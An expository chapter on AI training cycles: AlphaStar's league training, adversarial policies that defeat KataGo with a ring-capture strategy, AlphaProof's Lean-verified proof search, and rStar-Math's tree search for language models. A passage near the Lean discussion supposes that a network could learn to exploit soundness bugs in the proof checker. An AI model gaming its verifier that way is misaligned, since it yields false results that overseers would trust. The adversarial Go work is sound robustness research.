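### AlphaStar: human replays and a league of opponents

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. At each step, a player has about 10^26 possible actions, compared with at most 362 in Go, and a game takes thousands of steps. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced AlphaStar, which played without search and so had no amplification step like AlphaGo Zero's. Instead, reinforcement learning made actions more probable when they led to better results than the value estimate had predicted.

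Starting from random play would have made it very hard to discover new strategies. A program that has learned to fight with ground troops, for example, benefits from aircraft only if it constructs the right buildings, produces the aircraft and controls them well. Clumsy attempts make it lose more often, so training discourages it from using aircraft long before it becomes good at it.

Vinyals and colleagues therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, they penalised AlphaStar for moving too far from this imitation policy. In some games, they also rewarded it for following a strategy from the recordings, such as the order in which a human player built buildings.

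Self-play had another problem in StarCraft, where strategies can beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. A program that trains only against its latest version may cycle through these strategies without becoming stronger overall. To prevent this, the developers built a league of almost 900 players, most of them saved copies from earlier in training. The main agents, the programs meant to play humans, trained against both current opponents and saved copies. Other programs, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses. Some targeted the current main agents, and others looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

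The main agents played their most difficult past opponents most often. The probability of choosing an opponent was proportional to (1 − w)^p, where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and a higher p favours difficult opponents more. With p = 2, an opponent the agent beats half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

After 44 days of training, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of players. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it was not shown to be far better than the best humans. It also played under anonymous accounts, so the tests did not measure how well people could exploit it after studying its play.

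The developers measured the contribution of each part in smaller experiments, with one map, one race and less training.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Program that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| StarCraft's built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Strongest built-in opponent tested | 603 |
| Imitation of humans only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
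| Same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| Same, with human strategies as well | 1,540 |
| Same, with exploiters of the main agents | 1,693 |
| Same, with exploiters of the whole league | 1,824 |

Without human data, AlphaStar was worse than the game's "very easy" opponent. Starting from human games was not enough either. Reinforcement learning improved the imitation-trained agent by only 84 Elo points until the developers also used human data to guide the reinforcement learning. A much longer run from random play might have done better, so the experiment doesn't prove that human data is necessary. Language models also start from human examples, which makes them more like AlphaStar than AlphaGo Zero in that respect.

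Removing both kinds of exploiter lowered AlphaStar's rating by 284 points. Removing the past opponents as well lowered the rating only from 1,540 to 1,519, but it increased forgetting. AlphaStar's win rate against its most difficult past version fell from 71% to 46%. The rating barely reflected this weakness because it was based on average results.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

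In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see the numbers inside the network.

The first adversary beat a version of KataGo that played without search by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then prohibited such passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it found a different weakness. This adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls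 only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With ten million, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost most of its games. More simulations helped, but the search relied on the same network that misjudged the ring.

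The adversary otherwise plays so poorly that even amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied its games and then used the strategy without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. With that handicap, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people used the same strategy to beat ELF OpenGo and several other strong programs.

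### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. Within months, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences, training new adversaries against each one.

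| Defence | Simulations per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

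The 91% in the first row came from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The other adversaries in the table all used some form of the ring attack.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary it trained against. The next adversary could still usually beat it with a slightly different ring, which a human would find about as easy to handle as the previous one. One adversary won 81% of its games against the defended program, using less than 5% as much computation as that program. It won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations, so the defence did make attacks that use little computation less effective.

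The third defence tested a suggestion by KataGo's developer that the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and it might have learned a local rule for judging the safety of stones that fails on large rings. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but also lost to the ring attack. The researchers consider self-play a likely remaining cause, though they did not test this by training a comparable program in another way.

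### Positions that self-play rarely tests

Self-play corrects a mistake only if the opponent exploits it. If the network wrongly rates large rings as safe, one side may form a ring, but the other side uses the same network, so it rates the ring as safe too and doesn't attack it. The ring's owner may go on to win, which makes the wrong rating look correct. Each game's result is accurate, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the other side had attacked.

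Such a mistake can have almost no effect on a program's rating. If a fatal type of position arises in one ordinary game in a million, the program will lose about one extra game in a million. But it may lose nearly every game against an opponent that can bring about this position at will. KataGo's superhuman rating is therefore good evidence of its strength in the kinds of games strong players normally play, but not in every position the rules allow.

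Training against a wider variety of opponents might help, as it did for AlphaStar, and Tseng and colleagues suggest methods for doing this. They also think that training against enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, because defending against any single known attack takes little computation. Finding the attacks takes much more. In their nine rounds, it took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

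## AlphaProof: the same cycle with a proof checker

A mathematical proof in a formal language is text, like the output of a language model, but a program can check every step. No program can settle whether a legal argument is sound in the way that the rules of Go settle who won. DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's training cycle to formal proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

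### A proof as a one-player game

Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A proof in Lean usually consists of tactics, short commands that each carry out one step. Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One tactic splits the problem into two goals, one for even n and one for odd n. Another replaces n with 2k in the even case, so the first goal becomes showing that 4k² + 2k is even. After each tactic, Lean computes which goals remain, or returns an error if the step is invalid. When no goals remain, a core program called the kernel checks the whole proof.

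Lean therefore serves as both simulator and verifier. AlphaProof can search many steps ahead without mispredicting their results, and it gets a reward only for a proof that Lean's kernel accepts.

Proving a theorem involves no opponent, so AlphaProof can extend a single search tree until it finds a proof or reaches its search limit, whereas a Go program has to commit to a move and wait for a reply. But without an opponent, the tasks don't automatically get harder as the program improves.

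The number of possible steps is also unlimited. A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from, but a tactic is a line of text that can introduce any formula or cite any theorem in Lean's library. Each proof also needs a statement to prove, and mathematicians had written far too few statements in Lean to train a network. Go didn't have this problem because every game starts from an empty board.

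### Searching for a complete proof

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion adjustable numbers. It takes the remaining goals as input and outputs a policy, which suggests tactics, and a value, which is minus the estimated number of tactics the proof still needs. If a proof splits into several goals, the value counts only the longest branch. In the example above, if the even case needs two more tactics and the odd case three, the correct value is −3, not −5. This encourages the program to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

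The search uses almost the same Q + U rule as AlphaGo Zero. If the program expects to need T more tactics, then

Q = 0.99^(T − 1)

so Q is 1 for a goal that is one step from a proof, 0.91 at ten steps and 0.37 at a hundred. When the program chooses between tactics, it prefers a high Q, because one successful tactic is enough. When a tactic has split the problem, the program has to prove every part. It then replaces Q with 1 − Q, which directs the search to the part that looks hardest.

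The network suggests six tactics for each new position, and the search drops any that Lean rejects. The network suggests more tactics for positions that the search visits many times. With the settings that Hubert and colleagues published, a position gets a second set of six suggestions after about 2,150 visits.

### Eighty million statements from one million problems

Like AlphaStar, AlphaProof started from human examples instead of random play. Its network first learned to predict text from a large collection of code and mathematics, then imitated about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's library of human-written proofs.

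To get enough problems, the researchers trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand as the first training examples. The model then translated problems that already had a correct translation, and a fast version of AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent. Translations that passed became new training examples, which eventually numbered about 70,000, so the model improved by learning from its own verified translations.

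The finished translator turned about one million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, partly by translating each problem in several ways. On a test of 50 olympiad problems, it was right on the first try 60% of the time, but only a third of the time in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement. A wrong translation can still be useful for training, because it is a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the attempt just as reliably.

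Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days over the project, more than the 80,000 used for AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning. The equivalent work in Go took no extra compute.

### Learning only from finished proofs

During the main training run, a program called the matchmaker chose each statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. It favoured new statements and those that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others. If recent attempts had all failed, the statement's selection weight fell to a tenth, and after 12 proofs in a row it fell to a thousandth. The first attempt at a statement got 250 search simulations, and the budget rose after failures to a maximum of 16,000. The matchmaker kept the problems challenging as AlphaProof improved, as a steadily improving opponent does in self-play.

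In the distillation step, AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the visit counts at every position, whoever won the game, while AlphaProof's network learned only from completed proofs and disproofs. AlphaProof's policy learned to predict the tactics they used, and its value estimate learned to predict how many steps remained. The researchers discarded failed searches, so AlphaProof learned nothing from statements it never proved or disproved. MuZero had a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where it never scored a point. AlphaProof got past this problem with human examples and a supply of easy statements.

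The main run used 80,000 TPU-days, or about 220 TPU-years. This is close to the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's second run, though AlphaProof's chips were much faster. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved all but a fraction of its training statements. It also solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main contest for school students, with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that level even with far more search, so training had done more than reduce the amount of search needed.

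### Training on variants of one problem

When an ordinary search fails to solve a problem, Hubert and colleagues repeat the training cycle for that one problem. Gemini writes variants of it in Lean, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. It then uses the most promising variants as examples for writing more, producing hundreds of thousands of statements over as many as 15 iterations. A copy of the network trains on the original problem and its variants, using the same search and the same kind of matchmaker.

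Suppose a problem asks for every function with a certain property. One variant might assume that the function's graph is a straight line, and another might ask only for its value at zero. The network can prove these first and learn tactics that help with less restricted variants, so it trains on increasingly hard versions of one problem. This training produces a specialist network, and its gains don't carry over to unrelated problems unless the researchers also train the general network on the new proofs.

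The table shows how AlphaProof's results on two sets of competition problems changed with the amount of computation it used per problem. The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates.

| Method | Computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
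| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Using 360 times as much search added 10 to 12 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 to 17 points but used 1,000 times as much computation as the longer search, so these figures don't fully separate the effect of training from that of extra computation. The published results for search alone stop at 12 TPU-hours. Up to that point, search gained a little over four points for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, search alone would have reached about 56% and 53% with 500 TPU-days, only two or three points below the results with training. Search may well level off before then, in which case training on variants contributed more.

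At the largest budget, the 258 IMO problems together took about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training run. More computation improved AlphaProof's results on hard problems, but the amount needed for further improvement rose steeply.

### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof on that year's IMO problems, which were new to it. Lean's library lacked much of the geometry used in such contests, so a separate system handled the geometry problem. That system, AlphaGeometry 2, combines a language model, which suggests useful extra points and lines, with a program that works out their consequences. The times below come from Hubert and colleagues and from Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

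| Problem | Subject | Solved by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | – |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | – |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

Each solution earned the full seven points, for a total of 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof earned 21 of those points, including the seven for problem 6, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. The comparison with a medallist covers only the score, because contestants had just two sessions of four and a half hours.

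People and other software also helped. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, although in a side experiment the automatic translator also successfully translated the three that AlphaProof solved. Several problems required an answer as well as a proof, and Gemini supplied 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof searched for up to ten minutes per candidate and disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6.

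AlphaProof's failure in combinatorics was consistent with its results on past IMO problems. With 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved 73% of those in algebra and 76% in number theory, but only 20% in combinatorics. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good problems to learn from. Combinatorics problems can also be hard to state in Lean. For example, experts failed to translate problem 5 on the first day.

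A year later, general reasoning models beat this result without using Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO with proofs written in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score.

### Direct successors and general models

Some recent provers continue AlphaProof's method. *NanoProof* (2026) introduced an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. *Reap* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model through repeated rounds of tree search and reinforcement learning. The model solved 79.9% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of high-school competition problems, within 32 attempts each. AlphaProof had solved 96.3% of a corrected version with two TPU-minutes per problem. These programs make the method available to smaller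 research groups, but they haven't improved on its best results.

Other systems keep Lean as the verifier but drop the tree search. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), a model writes 32 complete proofs for each statement, and Lean's feedback serves as the reward. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and its amplification step is making many attempts.

DeepMind has published the best evidence on whether new theorems still depend on AlphaProof's method. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 353 open problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, stated in Lean. The agent combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof and a method for ranking and reusing partial proofs. It solved nine of the problems for a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for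 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences.

The researchers then removed parts of the agent and retested it on the nine problems it had solved. The simplest version, in which Gemini wrote a proof, read Lean's error messages and revised, solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the simplest version with smaller Gemini models solved any. Most of the ability evidently came from the general model, but adding AlphaProof as a tool still made the simple agent more efficient on two problems.

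The comparison is limited because AlphaProof ran without its strongest mode, training on variants. The full agent had also already solved all nine problems, so the test could not reveal any that only AlphaProof could solve. Still, Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specially trained provers to simple agents based on general models, and Aarhus University, where one co-author works, describes the strongest current systems in similar terms. The general models may have gained some of their skill from reinforcement learning on checked answers. If so, they continue the Go precedent indirectly, through a different training method.

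### Proofs by teams of agents

Formalisation, the translation of existing proofs into Lean, has become much faster. A community of experts earlier took about 18 months to check one difficult theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze, according to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the Lean version, which has 43.1 million lines. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, on the project's website, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a flaw in a published argument and worked around it. In November, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized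 in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

These projects show what organised agents can do with a reliable checker and a human proof to follow. The agents worked from a plan drawn up in advance, and the announcements credit this organisation rather than an AlphaZero-style cycle. Such projects could still help a future cycle by providing far more Lean proof data than the 300,000 steps AlphaProof had to learn from.

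Anyone can now use general models for smaller formalisations. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor needed special workflows in early 2026 but found them largely unnecessary by November. Their *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* gives a basic set of prompts for papers of up to 150 pages that rely only on Mathlib.

In several cases, AI systems found a proof in ordinary language, and Lean was used only afterwards. *LeanMarathon* (2026) formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems. A Gemini-based agent called Aletheia had solved the main case in one of the papers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, which took its models about three hours each on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with some Lean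 code, and that three of the papers without Lean code have since been removed from OpenAI's collection because of a sign error. AlphaProof needed Lean to find its proofs, but Lean was evidently not essential to finding most of these results.

It is hard to tell from announced successes how often such systems fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. The systems had to settle each problem in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, so these results don't contradict the successes on easier ones.

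### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

One objection to calling Lean a perfect verifier is that it can accept a proof of the wrong statement. Liehr and colleagues explain that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author thinks. For example, a translator could turn an open problem into an easy exercise by leaving out a condition, and Lean would accept the proof.

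This happened to Tsoukalas and colleagues. Two Erdős problems asked about the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that it contains. Density has several definitions, and the agent's proofs used one that didn't match the intended question. After the definitions were corrected, the agent solved the intended versions too. It also settled a question from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems, but only for real-valued functions. Green then clarified that he had meant complex-valued ones. For the number sequences, the researchers made the agent first prove that each Lean definition produced the correct opening terms. They also reviewed successful results by hand.

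The objection is weaker against AlphaProof's training. The network has to learn which steps prove a given statement, and it can learn that as well from a mistranslated statement as from a faithful one. A mistranslation does harm when someone relies on the final theorem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalisations, warns that people still need to check whether the statements match the original papers. Reading a statement is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

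Errors in the checker itself would be more serious for training, because a network could learn to exploit them. Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof, and recommends extra tests for AI-written code. A separate final check confirmed that AlphaProof's proofs used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. The "interestingness" measure in AlphaProof's matchmaker reflects only whether a statement is new or AlphaProof's recent attempts at it have had mixed results. A dull calculation that AlphaProof solves half the time scores higher than a famous conjecture it never solves. Hubert and colleagues consider mathematical taste an open research question. They also point out that competition problems draw on a fixed library of concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones. A training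 cycle like AlphaProof's can make a prover better at proving the statements it receives, but people or another system must choose the statements and invent the concepts.

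## rStar-Math: tree search and distillation in a small language model

AlphaProof could search for proofs because Lean checks every step. Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, where a program can usually check only the final answer. Since 2022, researchers have run the training cycle on language models using only a check of the final answer, at first without search.

### Filtering a model's own solutions

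In the simplest version, a model writes solutions to many problems, and the developers keep the ones that end in the right answer and train the model on them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The model tried each problem once per round. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-J on the correct solutions and used that copy in the next round.

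This loop stalls when the model stops solving new problems, because a failed attempt adds nothing to the training data. As a remedy, Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J the correct answer to each problem it had failed and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained it on that reasoning as if it had never seen the answer. With this addition, GPT-J learned to add numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds without the remedy, and only to 10.7% after ten more rounds with it. GPT-J learned from little more than a quarter of the GSM8K training problems because it never solved the rest.

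Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar method, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models and sampled 32 solutions per mathematics problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. One round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repeating the cycle helped slightly. On programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and scores fell in the second. Scores on the training problems kept rising, so the researchers suspected overfitting, meaning that the model was learning those particular problems instead of a general skill. They had only 2,342 programming problems, about a third as many as in mathematics.

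Singh and colleagues describe ReST-EM as a relative of expert iteration that replaces the tree search with random sampling, and they suggest adding search as future work.

### Reasoning steps as moves

In January 2025, Guan, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft added the search in *rStar-Math* (2025), combining MCTS with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's score on MATH rose from 58.8% to 90.0%, the same as o1-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's o1. The same month, DeepSeek reported that it had failed to make a similar cycle work.

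In rStar-Math, a position is a problem plus the steps written so far, and a move is the next step. Each step is a short explanation with Python code that carries it out. The policy, which is the language model, normally generates eight candidates for each step, and a solution can have up to 16 steps.

Suppose a shop sells three pens for $2 and the problem asks for the price of 18 pens. The first step might explain that 18 pens make six groups of three, with the code `groups = 18 / 3`. The program then runs the code for each candidate second step together with the first step's code. It discards `cost = group * 2` because the misspelt name causes an error, but it keeps `cost = groups * 3`, which runs without an error despite using the wrong price. The code filter removes steps that fail to run and does the arithmetic reliably, but it doesn't check whether a step makes sense.

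The other check compares the final answer with the known one. Guan and colleagues collected 747,000 problems with known answers, mostly from public collections, with some written by GPT-4. Each rollout, a complete attempt from question to final answer, scores +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The search adds this score to a running total, q, for every step on the path. A step that has led to three right answers and one wrong one has q = 2. Dividing by its four visits gives an average value, Q, of 0.5.

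To choose between candidate steps, the search uses a rule similar to AlphaGo Zero's:

Q + 2 · √(ln(visits to the previous step) / visits to this step)

If the search has visited the previous step 16 times, the step above scores 0.5 + 1.67 = 2.17. A step that failed on its only visit scores −1 + 3.33 = 2.33, so the search tries it again first. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's rule, this one ignores the probability the policy assigns to each step, so the policy influences the search only through the candidate steps it generates.

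rStar-Math runs 16 rollouts on most problems. The search tries every candidate once before it repeats any, so if all eight first steps pass the code filter, they get two rollouts each on average. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, so its search gave the network a much more precise target.

### A model that compares steps

With so few rollouts, Q can usually separate good steps from bad ones, but it can't reliably rank two good steps. Guan and colleagues therefore trained a second 7-billion-parameter model, the preference model, to learn only from comparisons. It serves as the value estimate. At each point in a solution, they took the two candidates with the highest Q, which had to lead to right answers, and the two with the lowest, which had to lead to wrong ones. This gives four pairs of a good step and a bad step. For each pair, training reduces

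−log σ(r_good − r_bad)

where each r is the preference model's score for a step, between −1 and 1, and σ converts the difference into a probability that the first step is better. If both steps get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the good step scores 0.6 and the bad one 0.2, the loss falls to 0.51. The model never has to learn whether a step deserves 0.6 or 0.7.

The comparisons helped a little. The final system scored 89.4% on MATH with the preference model and 88.2% with a model trained to predict Q directly. Evaluating individual steps helped more, since the system scored 82.6% with a model that could evaluate only finished solutions.

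The policy learned from complete solutions. For each problem, Guan and colleagues selected the two correct solutions whose steps had the highest average Q, then trained the Qwen model to write them. They restarted from the original model in every round, as the two earlier projects had done.

rStar-Math also compared tree search with filtering by training the original model on solutions that the round 3 policy had written without a tree search. The model scored 72.4% on MATH after training on randomly chosen correct solutions, 73.4% after training on the best of 32 attempts, and 78.4% after training on solutions from the tree search. The advantage of tree search may come partly from extra computation, because the search made many more attempts at the hardest problems.

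### Four rounds

The researchers changed the procedure in every round, so the rounds are less alike than AlphaGo Zero's.

| Round | Model that wrote the solutions | Search | Training problems solved | Olympiad-level problems solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 8 rollouts | 60% | 21% | 2 weeks |
| 2 | Round 1 policy | 16 rollouts | 67% | 56% | 3 days |
| 3 | Round 2 policy | 16 rollouts, guided by the preference model | 78% | 62% | 3 days |
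| 4 | Round 3 policy | Same, with up to 128 more rollouts on unsolved problems | 90% | 81% | 1 week |

Round 1 also produced a preference model, but it was of little use because the values from eight rollouts were too noisy. Round 2 produced the first reliable one. In round 3, this model gave each new step a starting score, so the search could favor promising steps before running several rollouts. Round 4 used more computation on problems that were still unsolved.

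Generating the solutions for rStar-Math took almost four weeks in total, on 80 GPUs in the first round and 60 in the others, while a single round of AlphaGo Zero took less than an hour.

The next table gives the results after each round. AIME is a contest for strong American high-school students, and the 2024 set has 30 problems. For the scores with search, the program wrote 8 solutions to each MATH problem and 16 to each AIME problem, and the preference model chose the best.

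| Round | MATH, policy alone | Gain | MATH, with search | Gain | AIME solved, policy alone | AIME solved, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.8% | – | – | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 69.6% | 10.8 | 75.2% | – | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 73.6% | 4.0 | 86.6% | 11.4 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 75.8% | 2.2 | 87.0% | 0.4 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 | 78.4% | 2.6 | 89.4% | 2.4 | 8 | 15 |

On MATH, the gains shrank quickly and then recovered slightly in round 4, when the search used more computation. The policy's gains on AIME didn't shrink, but they were only one or two problems out of 30, which could easily be luck. On College Math, a set of university problems, the policy gained 2.9, 1.2, 3.9 and 2.9 points, with no clear trend. Four rounds are too few to show whether the gains would have continued. On GSM8K, the policy alone never got back to its starting score of 91.6%.

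Most of the improvement with search came in round 2, when a working preference model replaced a poor one, a one-time gain. Guan and colleagues also paired the round 1 policy with the later preference models, and it scored 87.0% on MATH with the round 4 model. The better preference model alone therefore accounts for 11.8 of the 14.2 points that the full system gained between rounds 1 and 4.

As in Go, distillation captured only part of the benefit of search. After four rounds, the policy alone was still 11 points behind the full system on MATH and solved about half as many AIME problems. But the benefit of extra search leveled off much sooner than in Go. Increasing the number of solutions per problem to 64 added only 0.6 points on MATH and one more solved problem on AIME. In an online discussion of *rStar-Math*, the researchers said that AIME performance nearly levels off at 64 solutions and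 that they did not try more because of the cost. The preference model may limit the gains, because there is no answer key during a test and a correct solution helps only if the preference model picks it.

The cycle ended when the useful problems ran out. The researchers examined 20 of the problems still unsolved after round 4 and found that 19 had wrong answers in the dataset, so a correct solution would have been marked wrong. They expect that harder problems would allow further improvement, but someone has to supply those problems with correct answers.

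### Help from larger and stronger models

The parallel with AlphaGo Zero is weaker because the solutions in round 1 came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model more than 30 times as large as the model in training. According to the paper's summary, rStar-Math works "without distillation from superior models", but this is true only of the later rounds. The policy alone gained 10.8 points on MATH from DeepSeek's solutions and 8.8 points from the three rounds that followed.

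Those later rounds took the small policy beyond its teacher, DeepSeek's model, which scores 75.3% on MATH without search. The policy passed that score in round 3, and the final policy solved eight AIME problems to the teacher's four. Still, more conventional training can do as well on some tests. Alibaba's further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 82.6% on MATH without search, four points above the round 4 policy, although it does worse on a collection of olympiad problems.

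Second, only one of the paper's four models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, went through the cycle. Because they had few GPUs, Guan and colleagues trained the other three only once, on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fourth round, and reused its final preference model. Training on these solutions raised the score of Microsoft's Phi3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, from 41.4% to 68.0% on MATH. Search guided by the preference model, which is almost twice Phi3-mini's size, raised it to 86.4%. The results for these three models show that the solutions are useful to other models, but they are not further examples of a model improving itself.

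### Turning game searches into lessons

rStar-Math borrowed the search method from Go. A project from September 2026 instead used searches from actual games to train language models. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained small MuZero-style programs to play Connect Four, simplified Othello and two other board games. Each program learned by self-play and then ran 50 simulations per move, while the researchers recorded the move it chose, the alternatives and the likely replies.

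They replayed these records in the game software to check them and converted them into text, leaving out the visit counts and numerical values. For example, a record might become an explanation that dropping a disc in column d blocks three in a row, while column a would let the opponent win on the next turn. Other examples cover simpler questions about a position, such as which moves are legal. The training set has about 15,600 examples.

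The researchers tried two ways of training Qwen3-4B-Base, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter base model. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the explanations. In the second, called on-policy self-distillation, it received only the position and wrote its own answer. A frozen copy of the model, which also received the explanation, assigned probabilities to each next word of that answer. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so the model was corrected on its own reasoning.

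As a control, the researchers repeated the second method with examples from a rule-based player that never searches. If search records contain something especially valuable, they should produce much better results than that player's moves.

| Source of examples | Training method | Mean of six mathematics tests | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.1 | 15% |
| Search | Reproducing explanations | 30.3 | 20% |
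| Rule-based player | On-policy self-distillation | 33.9 | 35% |
| Search | On-policy self-distillation | 36.6 | 45% |

The training set did not include the games in the last column, though one of them, 6-by-6 Othello, resembles a training game.

The rule-based player produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics and two-thirds of the improvement in games won, so most of the benefit did not depend on search. The training method mattered more than search, since rule-based examples with the better method outperformed search examples with the worse one. Search added 2.7 points in mathematics and 10 percentage points in games won, but these differences come from training with a single random seed. The mathematics score also depends on the test setup. The settings that gave 36.6 in one setup gave only 31.9 in another.

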